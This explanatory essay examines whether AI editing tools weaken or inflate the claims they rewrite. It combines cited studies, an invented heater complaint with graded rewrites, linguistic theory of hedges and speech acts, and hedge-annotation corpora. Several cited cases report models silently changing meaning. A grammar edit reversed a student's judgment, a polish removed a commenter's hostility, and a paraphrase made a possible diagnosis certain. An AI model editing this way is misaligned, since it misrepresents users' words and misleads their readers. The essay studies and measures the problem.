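# Measuring whether AI editing tools weaken the claims they rewrite

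## What AI editing can change in a claim

AI editing tools revise text that someone has written. Current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write in response to requests. People use these tools to fix grammar, smooth awkward sentences or make an email more formal, both in chatbots such as ChatGPT and in ordinary software. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, writing makes up about 40% of work messages to ChatGPT, and two-thirds of all writing requests concern text the user has supplied.

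An AI editing tool turns a source text into a rewrite. Weakening occurs when the rewrite makes an accusation less plain, adds hedging, or makes a judgment less severe. Inflation is the opposite change, and studies disagree about which is more common.

### What the requests ask for

Polishing means rewriting a text to improve it while keeping its meaning. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, gave their models a request that a user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." These two goals can conflict. Style guides treat shouting, profanity, repeated punctuation and intensifiers (words such as "utterly") as faults, so a model asked to improve a message will tend to remove them. But they are also how angry writers usually show anger, and the request doesn't specify whether that anger is part of the meaning.

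A request to paraphrase is, in principle, narrower than a request to improve, because it asks only for the same content in other words. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation, among others, for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. The paraphrase by Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, stated that the disease was the cause.

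Grammar correction, which seems the safest kind of AI editing, covers two different tasks. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) separates minimal-edit correction, which fixes grammar, spelling and punctuation but leaves the phrasing alone, from fluency-oriented correction, which allows many words to be replaced. Models told only to correct grammatical errors do a good deal of both. They swap synonyms and rephrase clauses that had nothing wrong with them, which *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) calls over-correction. One likely reason is that the instruction doesn't specify which edits are allowed.

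Over-correction can change the argument itself. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, print a student's draft on self-driving cars, which says that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and "perhaps America is not ready". Asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's judgment, removed the "perhaps" and added a condition the student never set. In the experiment's main runs, the models also had an expert's comments on the draft, so the task was probably looser than a plain request to fix the grammar.

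Some editing requests call for a change to the claim. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of automated claim checking, includes among its everyday requests one for "a more cautious and conservative tone". A user who sends that request is asking for a weaker claim, and the tool should provide it. Commercial menus are vaguer. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* lists Proofread separately from Rewrite, and offers Friendly, Professional and Concise as tones for rewriting. It is unclear whether someone who clicks Professional on a complaint wants the complaint itself made milder.

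In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to change only the aspects of a text they were asked to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a related passage from the October 2026 edition, under which a model may point out that the user could come to regret an angry email but should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. A tool that softens the email without comment does roughly what the passage rules out.

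### How a rewrite can lose content and stay true

Consider an invented complaint about an invented firm:

> Harlow Heating knew the heater was faulty, sold it anyway, and killed two tenants. Disgraceful!

Suppose a complaint says that Harlow knowingly sold a faulty heater and killed two tenants, and an editing tool rewrites this as "A faulty heater was sold and two tenants died." The rewrite is fluent, and it is true if the complaint is accurate, because the original claim entails it. One sentence entails another when the first cannot be true unless the second is true too. But the rewrite does not entail the original. It would also be true if a private seller had sold the heater in good faith and the tenants had died in a car crash.

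So a check for false statements will miss a weakened claim. An editor will find no factual error in the rewrite and no contradiction with the source text. Inflation is easier to catch this way, because a rewrite that changes "may" to "is" makes a claim that the source text does not support. To find weakening, an editor has to ask what a reader could learn from the source text but not from the rewrite.

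### Evaluative strength and its parts

A judgement's evaluative strength is how severe and certain it is, and how clearly it is directed at someone. The most basic check is whether the edited text still contains the claim, because a deleted claim has no certainty or severity to compare.

Any claim in a text has a degree of expressed certainty, which is how sure the wording makes it sound. A hedge is wording that lowers expressed certainty ("may", "suggests"), and a booster is wording that raises it ("clearly", "proves"). Belem and colleagues illustrate the range with a woman who "might have committed fraud" and one who "definitely committed fraud". They rightly separate expressed certainty from factual accuracy, because "definitely" expresses the same certainty even if the woman is innocent.

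Severity is how bad the wording makes an act or outcome seem. Writers commonly lower it with a euphemism, a mild or indirect expression used in place of a harsher or more direct one. Responsibility attribution is how clearly the text conveys who did something and whether they meant to. Certainty, severity and responsibility attribution together make up accusatory force, which is how clearly a text conveys that an identified party did a specified wrong.

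An edit can weaken one part of a claim while strengthening another. "Harlow Heating may have murdered two tenants" is less certain than the original complaint, but the accusation is more severe and more strongly suggests intent. A single score for overall strength might show no change.

Stance and tone are also distinct from strength. Stance is the position a text takes for or against something. All the versions of the Harlow complaint that name the firm are against it, including those that accuse it of much less, so an unchanged stance is poor evidence of unchanged strength. Tone is the manner of a text, such as polite, angry or formal, not what it asserts. A murder indictment makes a very strong accusation in calm, formal language, while a furious complaint about the weather accuses no one. Tone and strength are hard to separate in practice because the same words often affect both. For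 example, "may" can express real doubt or politeness.

Five rewrites of the complaint, each designed to change one thing, show the parts at work.

| Name | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | Harlow Heating knew the heater was faulty, nevertheless sold it, and killed two tenants. Disgraceful! | Tone |
| Hedged | Harlow Heating may have known the heater was faulty, sold it anyway, and killed two tenants. Disgraceful! | Expressed certainty |
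| Euphemistic | Harlow Heating knew the heater had performance issues, sold it anyway, and as a result two tenants lost their lives. Disgraceful! | Severity |
| Agentless | A faulty heater was sold and two tenants died. Disgraceful! | Responsibility attribution |
| Verdict deleted | Harlow Heating knew the heater was faulty, sold it anyway, and killed two tenants. | Disputed |

The connective rewrite is a little stiffer than the source text and accuses Harlow of precisely as much. In the hedged rewrite the doubt falls only on what Harlow knew; the sale and the deaths are as firm as before. But the knowledge is what turns a bad sale into a wicked one, so the small edit costs the accusation a great deal. (It also leaves "anyway" stranded, since nobody sells a thing "anyway" without having known of a reason not to.)

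It is hard to lower a claim's severity without changing anything else. Harlow is the subject of "killed", but the subject of "lost their lives" has to be the tenants, so the euphemistic rewrite needs "as a result" to keep the cause. Even then, some readers will feel that the firm is less directly connected to the deaths. The agentless rewrite removes the seller, the knowledge and the killing. These all count as responsibility attribution because they bear on who did what and whether they meant to, though anyone listing separate claims would also record the claim about knowledge as missing.

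The remaining edit is the deletion of "Disgraceful!". This could be called a change of tone, because the word adds no fact, a copy-editor would strike it out, and any reader who learns that a firm knowingly sold a lethal heater can condemn the firm without it. But it is the only place where the writer openly passes judgement. Without it, the text could be a neutral report, and readers would have to infer whether the writer condemned the firm. The definitions above do not settle whether the deletion is a change of tone.

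Careful readers also don't reliably agree on easier cases. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four researchers in language processing judged whether rewrites of a total of 282 scientific claims had kept their meaning. They agreed that the meaning rarely changed but disagreed about which claims had changed.

### Who is affected

People who file complaints have the most obvious stake in how AI editing changes a claim. Chen and Chen cite an estimate that by late 2024 about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator showed signs of help from a language model. If staff at such an office sort complaints by seriousness, a person who sends the version of the Harlow complaint that doesn't say who was responsible may wait behind someone who described a smaller problem more bluntly.

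AI editing also affects the reader who sorts the comments. In another example from Chen and Chen, a commenter writes that "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and the model Llama-3.1-8B polishes this into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". A moderator who sees only the polished comment cannot tell that its writer was hostile. The polished comment also no longer says that a person will cause the incident. Many writers would be glad to lose the insult, and removing noise makes a message easier to read, but an edit becomes a problem when it removes something the reader needed.

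An AI editing tool may change a peer reviewer's judgment that an experiment is invalid to "raises some concerns", and the journal's editor may then act on the milder phrase. The tool may also strengthen a reporter's claim. If she writes "may have known" because her documents support no more than that, and the tool changes this to "knew", her newspaper prints an accusation it cannot defend, and Harlow is harmed.

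### The basic measuring tools

Researchers who want to measure such changes across thousands of texts cannot read them all, so they rely mostly on four instruments.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a text a category or score. Chen and Chen trained one on comments that people had rated for toxicity, then used it to score messages before and after polishing. It gave the "drunk moron" comment 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the polished version 0.01. Polishing may have removed the hostility, or the hostility may remain in a form that was absent from the unpolished writing used to train the classifier. Chen and Chen therefore retrained their classifiers on polished text to see how much of the signal they could recover.

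A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the list is treated as the coordinates of a point, an edit moves the point, and researchers can measure how far and in which direction, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with 86 student essays. However, no coordinate is labeled "certainty" or "severity", and a short distance doesn't prove that an accusation is intact. The hedged Harlow rewrite differs from its source text by a couple of words, so its point may well lie closer to the original than that of a harmless rewording of the whole complaint.

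A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for identical order to −1 for the exact reverse. Kendall's version compares the items in pairs. Suppose people rank four complaints from mildest to harshest as A, B, C, D, and a classifier ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. To measure "retention", Chen and Chen compute the rank correlation between the classifier's scores for the polished messages and the human ratings, then divide it by the same correlation for the originals. Because a rank correlation depends only on order, retention would be 100% even if polishing made every complaint exactly one point milder.

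A model judge is a language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human rater. Belem and colleagues showed a model judge the source text and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which was which, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale which text communicated the main finding with greater certainty. They repeated the question with the order reversed because model judges tend to favour one position. The answers are scored from −2 to 2, and a negative score means the rewrite is less certain than the source.

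To test the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. The judge's rank correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual. That is respectable, but the consensus was itself rough because the raters agreed only weakly with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement with people also doesn't show what determines the judge's scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) addresses this with edits much like the Harlow set, except that they inflate the claim. A model must make a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports with exactly one edit, keeping the facts and register the same and the length nearly the same. (The agentless rewrite, cut from fifteen words to ten, would probably fail on length.) The experimenter therefore knows the right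 answer for each pair in advance. A judge of certainty should give a lower score to the hedged Harlow rewrite but not to the connective one. If it gives both a lower score, it is scoring formality.

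## Theory: which changes of wording change what is said

The seemingly obvious reason for marking down the hedged Harlow rewrite but not the connective one is difficult to turn into a rule that also covers the harder rewrites. Linguists and philosophers, mostly working on other problems, have proposed several ways to separate what a writer says from how the writer says it, and their proposals do not quite agree.

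### Truth conditions

The simplest proposal is to compare truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. If two sentences have the same truth conditions, each entails the other, and any remaining difference is one of manner. "Sold it anyway" and "nevertheless sold it" have the same truth conditions. So do "died" and "passed away", so a euphemism need not change content. "Faulty" and "had performance issues" have different truth conditions. A heater built to be cheap and slow has performance issues without having a fault, and a heater that leaks carbon monoxide is faulty but may warm a room well.

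Entailment also shows whether an edit weakened or strengthened a claim. If the source text entails the rewrite but the rewrite doesn't entail the source, the edit weakened the claim. If only the rewrite entails the source, the edit strengthened it.

Turning an active sentence into a passive one doesn't change its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the pair "Mary saw John" and "John was seen by Mary", which express the same content even if choosing one over the other suggests something. Dropping the phrase that names the agent does remove content, and how much it removes depends on the verb. The linguist Fillmore (1968), in *Types of Lexical Information*, observed that buying and selling each involve someone who provides the goods, someone who receives them, the goods, and a sum of money, even when a speaker mentions only some of these. So "A faulty heater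 was sold" still entails that somebody sold it. Dying involves only the person who dies. The agentless Harlow rewrite therefore still implies that there was a seller but not that there was a killer, which is a loss of content whatever experiments find about how grammar affects blame.

Severity comes in degrees, which a plain division into true and false handles badly. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) proposed that a sentence can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. On his rough scale for American men, a man of five foot nine is tall to degree 0.55 and very tall to degree 0.2. One sentence entails another if it is never truer than the other, so "very tall" entails "tall". Lakoff did not take his exact numbers seriously, and only their order matters here. By the same logic, although a copy-editor would consider the change stylistic, a tool that shortens "a very dangerous heater" to "a dangerous heater"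 has weakened the claim.

Deleting "very" weakens a positive claim but strengthens a denial, because "The heater was not dangerous" is a stronger statement than "The heater was not very dangerous". A program that only counted intensifiers would record both deletions as weakening.

### Hedges on the claim and hedges on the commitment

Lakoff described hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He used the term more broadly than usual, and his list includes "very" and "literally" as well as "sort of". Many words on his list change which facts would make a sentence true. For example, he held that "technically" conveys that something satisfies a definition but lacks some other important feature. "Technically, Harlow knew about the fault" might be true if the report sat unread in a manager's inbox.

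Lakoff judged "A robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird, but he judged the same sentence about a chicken to be true or close to it. If he is right, "The heater was sort of faulty" is false of a heater that was plainly faulty, so an editor who inserts "sort of" replaces the original claim with an incompatible one.

In "I suppose that Harlow knew", the words "I suppose" don't change the claim about Harlow. Lakoff, crediting the observation to Robin Lakoff, called such a sentence a hedged assertion. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit and named the two sorts of hedge. Approximators change the content of a statement, either by loosening a description ("somewhat faulty") or by rounding a quantity ("about two years"). Shields keep the content the same but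 change how far the speaker vouches for it. A plausibility shield expresses doubt ("I think", "probably"), and an attribution shield attributes the claim to someone else ("according to the tenants"). Gribanova and Gaidukova applied the scheme to interviews and political speeches in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, where they describe shields as modifying the truth value of an utterance. That wording is unfortunate, because adding "I think" to a claim that Harlow knew doesn't affect whether he or she did.

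The truth-conditional proposal gives the wrong result for shields such as "I think". Ordinary readers take "I think Harlow knew" as a weaker commitment to the same claim as "Harlow knew", and they are surely right. But neither sentence entails the other, because one is about the writer's opinion and the other is about the firm. Judged strictly by entailment, they are different claims, and neither is stronger.

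Philosophers of language distinguish assertion from conjecture. Suppose one person asserts that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy and another conjectures it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts explains, they put forward the same content, and both are right if the black hole is there. But a conjecture needs less evidence than an assertion, so "How do you know?" is a fair reply only to the assertion.

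The "may" in the hedged Harlow rewrite fits either description. Semanticists often treat it as part of the content, which makes "Harlow may have known" true if the evidence leaves the possibility open. In conversation, it works much like "I think". We can measure weakening without choosing between these readings, because on both the writer now needs less evidence about what Harlow knew.

### What a writer takes for granted and what a reader infers

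"Harlow knew the heater was faulty" commits the writer to the fault as well as to the firm's awareness of it. Verbs like "know" are factive. Fillmore noted that a speaker who uses "know" presupposes the truth of the clause that follows. The standard test is to negate the sentence and check whether the presupposition remains. "Harlow did not know the heater was faulty" still presupposes the fault, and so does "Harlow may have known". A firm can believe that a sound heater is faulty, however, so a tool that changes "knew" to "believed" removes the writer's claim that the heater was faulty without adding anything that looks like a hedge. The accusation against the firm is still almost as serious, because a firm that sells a heater it believes to be lethal is hardly better than one that knows it is.

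A verb that looks mild can be harsher than it seems because of what it presupposes. On Fillmore's analysis, "The tenants accused Harlow of selling the heater" presupposes that the tenants thought the sale was bad and asserts that they named Harlow as the seller. "The tenants criticised Harlow for selling the heater" presupposes that they believed Harlow was the seller and asserts that they condemned the sale. An editor who chooses "criticised" as the softer word might therefore present the disputed point, whether Harlow sold the heater, as already settled, at least among the tenants. Marková (1978), in *Verbs of judging and acts of judging*, objected that only a psychological study of how people judge could reveal what these verbs presuppose. Such a study seems feasible, since Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014), in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, had people judge 28 verbs of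 moral criticism on 10 features and found that they largely agreed.

Readers also infer things that the writer has neither stated nor presupposed. Philosophers, following Paul Grice, speak of conversational implicature when a speaker means more than the words conventionally mean and relies on the hearer to work out the rest. Most people who read the agentless Harlow rewrite will conclude that the heater killed the tenants, because there is little other reason to mention the sale and the deaths together. But the writer could still add that the tenants died in a car crash without contradicting the rewrite, which would not be possible after "killed two tenants".

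An edit that turns a stated charge into an implicature may therefore weaken the accusation even if readers end up with the same belief. According to the Stanford entry, a person who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may well hope the smoker will quit, but has not necessarily suggested it. Likewise, a writer who mentions a sale alongside two deaths may hope that readers will blame the seller, but has not accused anybody.

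### Accusing as an act

Accusing, promising and apologising are things people do with words. Philosophers call these speech acts, and use "illocutionary force" for the kind of act a speaker performs with a given content. "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

The entry describes John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken's scheme, which defines each force by seven features: the purpose of the act, the strength of that purpose, any special way of achieving it, restrictions on the content, conditions that must already hold, the mental state the speaker expresses, and the strength of that state. An accusation fits the scheme fairly well. Its purpose is to describe how things are, its content must be that a particular party did something, and the accuser must regard the deed as wrong.

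Several edits that look stylistic alter one of these features. Changing "testified" to "said" in "The caretaker testified that Harlow knew" removes the special way of achieving the purpose, because someone who testifies invokes the authority of a witness. The hedged rewrite lowers the strength. The agentless rewrite breaks the restriction on content, because a sentence that mentions no party reports a misfortune instead of making an accusation.

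None of this requires the verb "accuse", which does not occur in the Harlow complaint. Searle made the general point against J. L. Austin, who began the study of speech acts and classified them largely by listing English verbs. But Austin also distinguished two senses of "blame" in *How To Do Things with Words*, and the distinction applies to the Harlow set. In one sense, to blame is to hold someone responsible. Austin classed this as a verdictive, an act of delivering a finding on evidence or reasons. In the other, to blame is to adopt an attitude towards someone. He classed this as a behabitive, a reaction to other people's conduct, along with thanking and apologising. Findings can be sound or unsound, while reactions are especially open to insincerity. The body of the Harlow complaint holds the firm responsible. "Disgraceful!" expresses an attitude and may also deliver a finding. Austin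 would not have insisted on a sharp boundary, since he said that verdictives concern value or fact "so far as these are distinguishable".

### Words that condemn

Some words both describe and condemn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls these words thick, with "cruel" as one example, and contrasts them with thin words such as "bad" and "wrong". A tenant who calls a landlord cruel condemns him and also conveys, roughly, that he made people suffer and didn't care.

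Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the disapproval in a word like "cruel" can be separated. On one view, "cruel" is a neutral description with disapproval attached, and a careful editor could keep the description and leave out the disapproval. John McDowell disputes this with his disentangling argument, one of the topics of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. He argues that cruel acts may have nothing in common that a person could recognise without some grasp of why people condemn them. Someone who had learned only the neutral description would then misjudge new cases, for example by refusing to call a humiliating joke cruel because nobody was hurt. Another view is that the disapproval is not part of the word's meaning but something speakers usually convey by using it.

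Thick words are the easy case when comparing texts. If a tool deletes "cruel", all sides agree that the text loses at least some description. They disagree only about replacements such as "caused suffering without concern", which keeps all the description on the first view but changes it on McDowell's.

Swear words are at the other extreme. In *The expressive dimension*, Potts argued that expressives such as "damn" and "bastard" belong to a dimension of meaning separate from description and act directly on the context of the conversation. One piece of evidence is that the attitude they express is usually the speaker's. As Sauerland (2007) explains this point in *Beyond Unpluggability*, anyone who says a sentence containing "that damn bastard John" conveys a low opinion of John, however deeply the phrase is embedded. If a reporter writes "The caretaker says the damn heater was faulty", the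 irritation is normally the reporter's.

Potts also held that no paraphrase in descriptive words ever fully satisfies speakers. Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, gives the example of "a damn bad lawyer", which "a very bad lawyer" does not adequately capture. This second argument is weaker because, as *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) points out, people also struggle to paraphrase "the" and "however", which express no attitude to anyone. Zimmermann (2007), in *I like that damn paper*, questioned whether expressive and descriptive meaning are really separate. But if they are even roughly separate, a tool that removes "damn" from a complaint leaves the accusation intact and loses information about the person making it.

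### Scales of force and engagement

The appraisal framework, which J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White set out in *The Language of Evaluation* (2005), treats all these resources as parts of one system. Attitude covers the feelings and judgements a writer expresses. Engagement covers how the writer deals with other possible views; teaching slides from the University of Reading (2018) describe it as expanding or contracting the space for them. "Harlow may have known" expands that space, and "Harlow obviously knew" contracts it. Graduation turns meanings up or down, and the linguistics teaching page *Appraisal* divides it into force, which makes a message more or less intense, and focus, which makes it sharper or blurrier. "Utterly disgraceful" has more force than "disgraceful", while "a scandal of sorts" has a blurred focus. (Force here means intensity and has nothing to do with Austin's illocutionary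 force.)

These scales are useful for recording which way an edit has moved a text, but they were not meant to separate substance from tone. A drop in force may be a loss of content, as when an edit weakens "very dangerous", or only a calmer tone, as when it removes a second exclamation mark. The framework is also hard to learn. According to the Reading slides, which report on a course in dissertation writing, students met too many of its options at once to digest them. A few plain questions would work better for annotators comparing thousands of complaints.

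### Four tests

Four such questions follow from the theories above.

1. Does each text entail the other? This is the truth-conditional test, and it covers presuppositions as well as what the writer asserts.
2. Would the same evidence defend both texts? This comes from the difference between assertion and conjecture, and it picks up hedges that leave the content alone.
3. Could the accused give the same denial to both? An accusation names a party who can answer it, so a change in what would count as an answer is a change in the accusation.
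4. Does the author still make the same moral judgement? This concerns what the author has openly condemned, and leaves aside what a reader might go on to condemn.

Applied to the five Harlow rewrites, they give these answers.

| Rewrite | Mutual entailment | Same evidence | Same denial | Same judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hedged | No | No | Yes | Yes, but of a doubtful act |
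| Euphemistic | No | No | No | Yes, but of a milder act |
| Agentless | No | No | No | No |
| Verdict deleted | Disputed | Yes | Yes, on the facts | No |

The connective rewrite passes every test, as a pure change of tone should, but the agentless rewrite fails them all. Someone could defend it with a sales receipt, an inspection report and two death certificates, none of which need mention Harlow. The firm has no reason to deny it, since it could say "We did not sell that heater" without contradicting any of it. The rewrite keeps "Disgraceful!", but the word now condemns a state of affairs instead of the firm.

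The euphemistic rewrite loses less of the meaning, but the tests still detect the loss. A file of complaints about slow heating would show that Harlow knew of "performance issues", but not that it knew of a dangerous fault. Harlow could fully answer the original charge of selling a faulty heater by saying "There was nothing wrong with the heater beyond its speed", but that reply would not answer the rewrite.

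The denial test misses the difference between the source text and the hedged rewrite, because "We did not know" is a natural denial of both. Yet the two claims need different evidence. To defend the source text, the writer would need something like an internal memo proving that Harlow knew of the fault. For the rewrite, it might be enough that an engineer had posted a warning to the firm. The denial test is therefore good at detecting changes in who did what but poor at detecting changes in certainty. So no single test should replace the others, although the entailment test is tempting to use alone because software can run it automatically. A rewrite that passes all four tests has changed only the tone, and one that fails any of them needs a closer look.

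### Is "Disgraceful!" part of the claim?

When a tool deletes "Disgraceful!", the documents that defend the complaint stay the same and so does every factual denial open to Harlow. The author's open condemnation is gone. The result of the entailment test depends on philosophy, because the deletion removes content only if two things are true:

- "Disgraceful!" states something that can be true or false.
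- The facts in the rest of the complaint do not already entail it.

Those who think evaluation is a matter of manner reject the first condition. On their view, the exclamation expresses an attitude, as "damn" does. They can point out that two people may agree on every fact about a case and still dispute the verdict. In Lakoff's example, a member of the New Left calls Richard Nixon a murderer and a Republican spokesman denies it. Lakoff says the two may agree completely on what Nixon did but differ in their values, meaning which criteria for being a murderer they consider important. No further evidence about Nixon's actions would settle their dispute. For the same reason, the evidence test does not detect when an edit removes a verdict.

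But "disgraceful" behaves differently from "damn" in a sentence. If the complaint read "The caretaker says the sale was disgraceful", the condemnation would be the caretaker's and the writer could disagree with it. People can also reason with the word, as in "If the sale was disgraceful, the firm should lose its licence; the sale was disgraceful; so the firm should lose its licence." That argument works only if "disgraceful" means the same in both places, and nobody is venting in the "if" clause. Using the word alone as an exclamation makes less difference than it might seem. The handbook chapter *Expressive meaning* quotes Roman Jakobson, who regarded even true interjections as "not components but equivalents of sentences". On that view, a tool that deletes an interjection deletes the equivalent of a whole sentence.

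The second condition has different opponents. Philippa Foot argued that some evaluations follow from facts. She thought that someone who grants that a remark gave offence by showing disrespect cannot deny that it was rude. If "disgraceful" works in the same way, the shortened complaint already entails the verdict, and deleting the verdict loses no content. So a philosopher who thinks moral judgements follow from the facts and one who thinks they state nothing would both pass the deletion on the entailment test, for opposite reasons.

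Foot's argument is less convincing for "disgraceful" than for "rude". Harlow could admit everything in the complaint and still justify what happened by saying that the night was deadly cold, no other heater was available, and the firm warned the tenants to keep a window open. Even if this is a bad justification, it contradicts only the word "Disgraceful!" and none of the facts in the complaint, which suggests that the word adds a claim. Even if the facts did entail that claim, a writer who states some facts has not asserted everything that follows from them.

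Still, those who call the deletion a change of manner are right that the text still accuses Harlow of knowingly selling a lethal heater. Annotators who had to give one answer to "Has the meaning changed?" would have to weigh the loss of the author's verdict against the survival of the accusation, and they might well disagree even if they read the two texts the same way. Recording the verdict and the accusation separately avoids this. A regulator who ranks complaints by danger could then ignore the deletion, while a researcher studying whether editing tools remove people's moral opinions would count it.

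## Annotated text: detecting hedges and measuring certainty

The four tests need a careful reader, but researchers began using readers' judgements to build software that detects expressed certainty long before people used language models as editors. Programs that collect facts from medical and biological papers can record guesses as facts. Most of these researchers wanted to prevent that, so they built detectors that work on one text at a time. Comparing a source text with its rewrite means running the detector on both and measuring the difference, which is harder than judging a single text.

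### Cue words and their scope

*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) presented more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Two linguists marked each cue, a word or phrase that expresses doubt, and its scope, the part of the sentence that the doubt covers, and a third settled their disagreements. The rule was to mark the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of" and the scope extends through "cystitis". The thickening is outside the scope because the radiologist reports it as a fact.

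Under the same rules, the scope of "may" in the hedged Harlow rewrite ends at "faulty", where its clause ends, so a perfect scope detector would correctly identify which words the new doubt applies to.

The linguists couldn't identify hedges from a word list alone. In a sentence about fruit-fly larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings, the word means "emerge" and expresses no doubt. "Cannot be excluded" raises a possibility, though it looks like a denial. "Or" expressed doubt in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports, where doctors offer alternative diagnoses, but in only 9% in the abstracts.

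*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams trained programs on this material and on paragraphs from Wikipedia. The organisers scored them by F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are flagged). On biology papers, the best scores were 86.4 out of 100 for flagging uncertain sentences, 81.3 for finding the exact cue words, and 57.3 for finding a cue together with the exact limits of its scope. The last score is not far below the 62.5 that the two linguists who marked BioScope's papers reached when Vincze and colleagues compared their full scopes.

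On Wikipedia, the best score for flagging sentences was only 60.2. The annotators had marked "weasel words", which sound substantive but are vague or unsupported, as in "some people claim". Their list includes "clearly" and "obviously", which makes sense for an encyclopedia because its editors want sources instead of assurances, but those words are boosters. If an editing tool changed "Harlow knew" to "Harlow clearly knew", a detector trained on the Wikipedia data might record the added certainty as new uncertainty.

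Even the best biology program is unreliable on individual pairs. Its precision and recall imply that it misclassified about 4% of the test sentences. If its errors on a source text and a rewrite were independent, it would report a false change in about 8% of pairs whose certainty had not changed, though shared wording should make the real figure lower. These errors largely cancel when results are averaged. The program also labels each sentence only as hedged or not, so it would give "Harlow probably knew" and "Harlow might have known" the same label.

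### Who is certain, and of what

*From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) introduced FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents that uses a finer scale of certainty. Annotators labelled 8,837 events as certain, probable or possible, and as having happened or not, with further labels for when a source doesn't know or takes no position.

The annotators told the levels of certainty apart by checking which continuations made sense after a sentence. "But it is possible that it didn't" makes no sense after "Harlow knew", so the knowledge is certain. That continuation makes sense after "Harlow probably knew", while "but it probably didn't" does not, so the knowledge is probable. Both make sense after "Harlow may have known", so the knowledge is only possible.

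Each label is also tied to a source. One sentence in the paper, about the Russian economy, begins "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK". Annotators first picked out the words that introduce a source, here "said" and "pretended". They then identified the sources, here the newspaper Izvestiya and the G-7 leaders. The scheme always counts the author of the text as a source too. Finally, annotators labelled each event once for each relevant source.

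| Event | Author | *Izvestiya* | G-7 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper said it | Certain | – | – |
| The leaders pretended | No position | Certain | – |
| Everything was OK | No position | Certainly not | Certain |

The paper gives the bottom row explicitly, and the other rows follow from the paper's rules. If an editing tool changed "said" to "revealed", the author would be vouching for the pretence, and therefore for the economy being in trouble. This would change two labels in the author's column, even though the tool had added no booster and removed no hedge. Saurí and Pustejovsky later described De Facto, a program that computes such labels, in *Assessing the Factuality Degree of Events in Text*.

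FactBank's annotators had to ignore what they knew about the world and about the reliability of sources. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) had ten ordinary readers per event judge 642 of the same events without that restriction. The readers often treated reported events as facts. At least six readers agreed on 500 of the events. FactBank's annotators had marked 156 of those 500 as events on which the author took no position, but readers judged 94 of the 156 certain to have happened. For example, all ten readers believed a company that "said" its finance chief had resigned.

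This matters when an edit changes "Harlow knew" to "The tenants said that Harlow knew". Under FactBank's rules, the author is no longer committed to the claim at all, yet many readers may believe it as firmly as before. Both results are valid, because FactBank's labels record what the writer has vouched for, which is what a libel lawyer would ask about, while the readers' labels record what the text leads people to believe.

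Both schemes label only the events that a text mentions, so a detector that averaged certainty over events would find no weakening in the Harlow rewrite that omits the agent.

### Rating how certain a finding sounds

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked for a rating instead of a category. Their annotators labelled 2,167 scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts. For 1,551 of them, the annotators rated on a six-point scale how certain the sentence sounded as a whole. For 1,760, they recorded which of six aspects the sentence expressed certainty or uncertainty about:

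- number ("approximately 250 individuals")
- extent ("mainly composed of agate")
- probability ("could possibly cure cancer")
- condition (a cure that depends on making a medicine shelf-stable)
- framing ("we suspect" against "we conclude")
- suggestion (what patients or scientists should do next)

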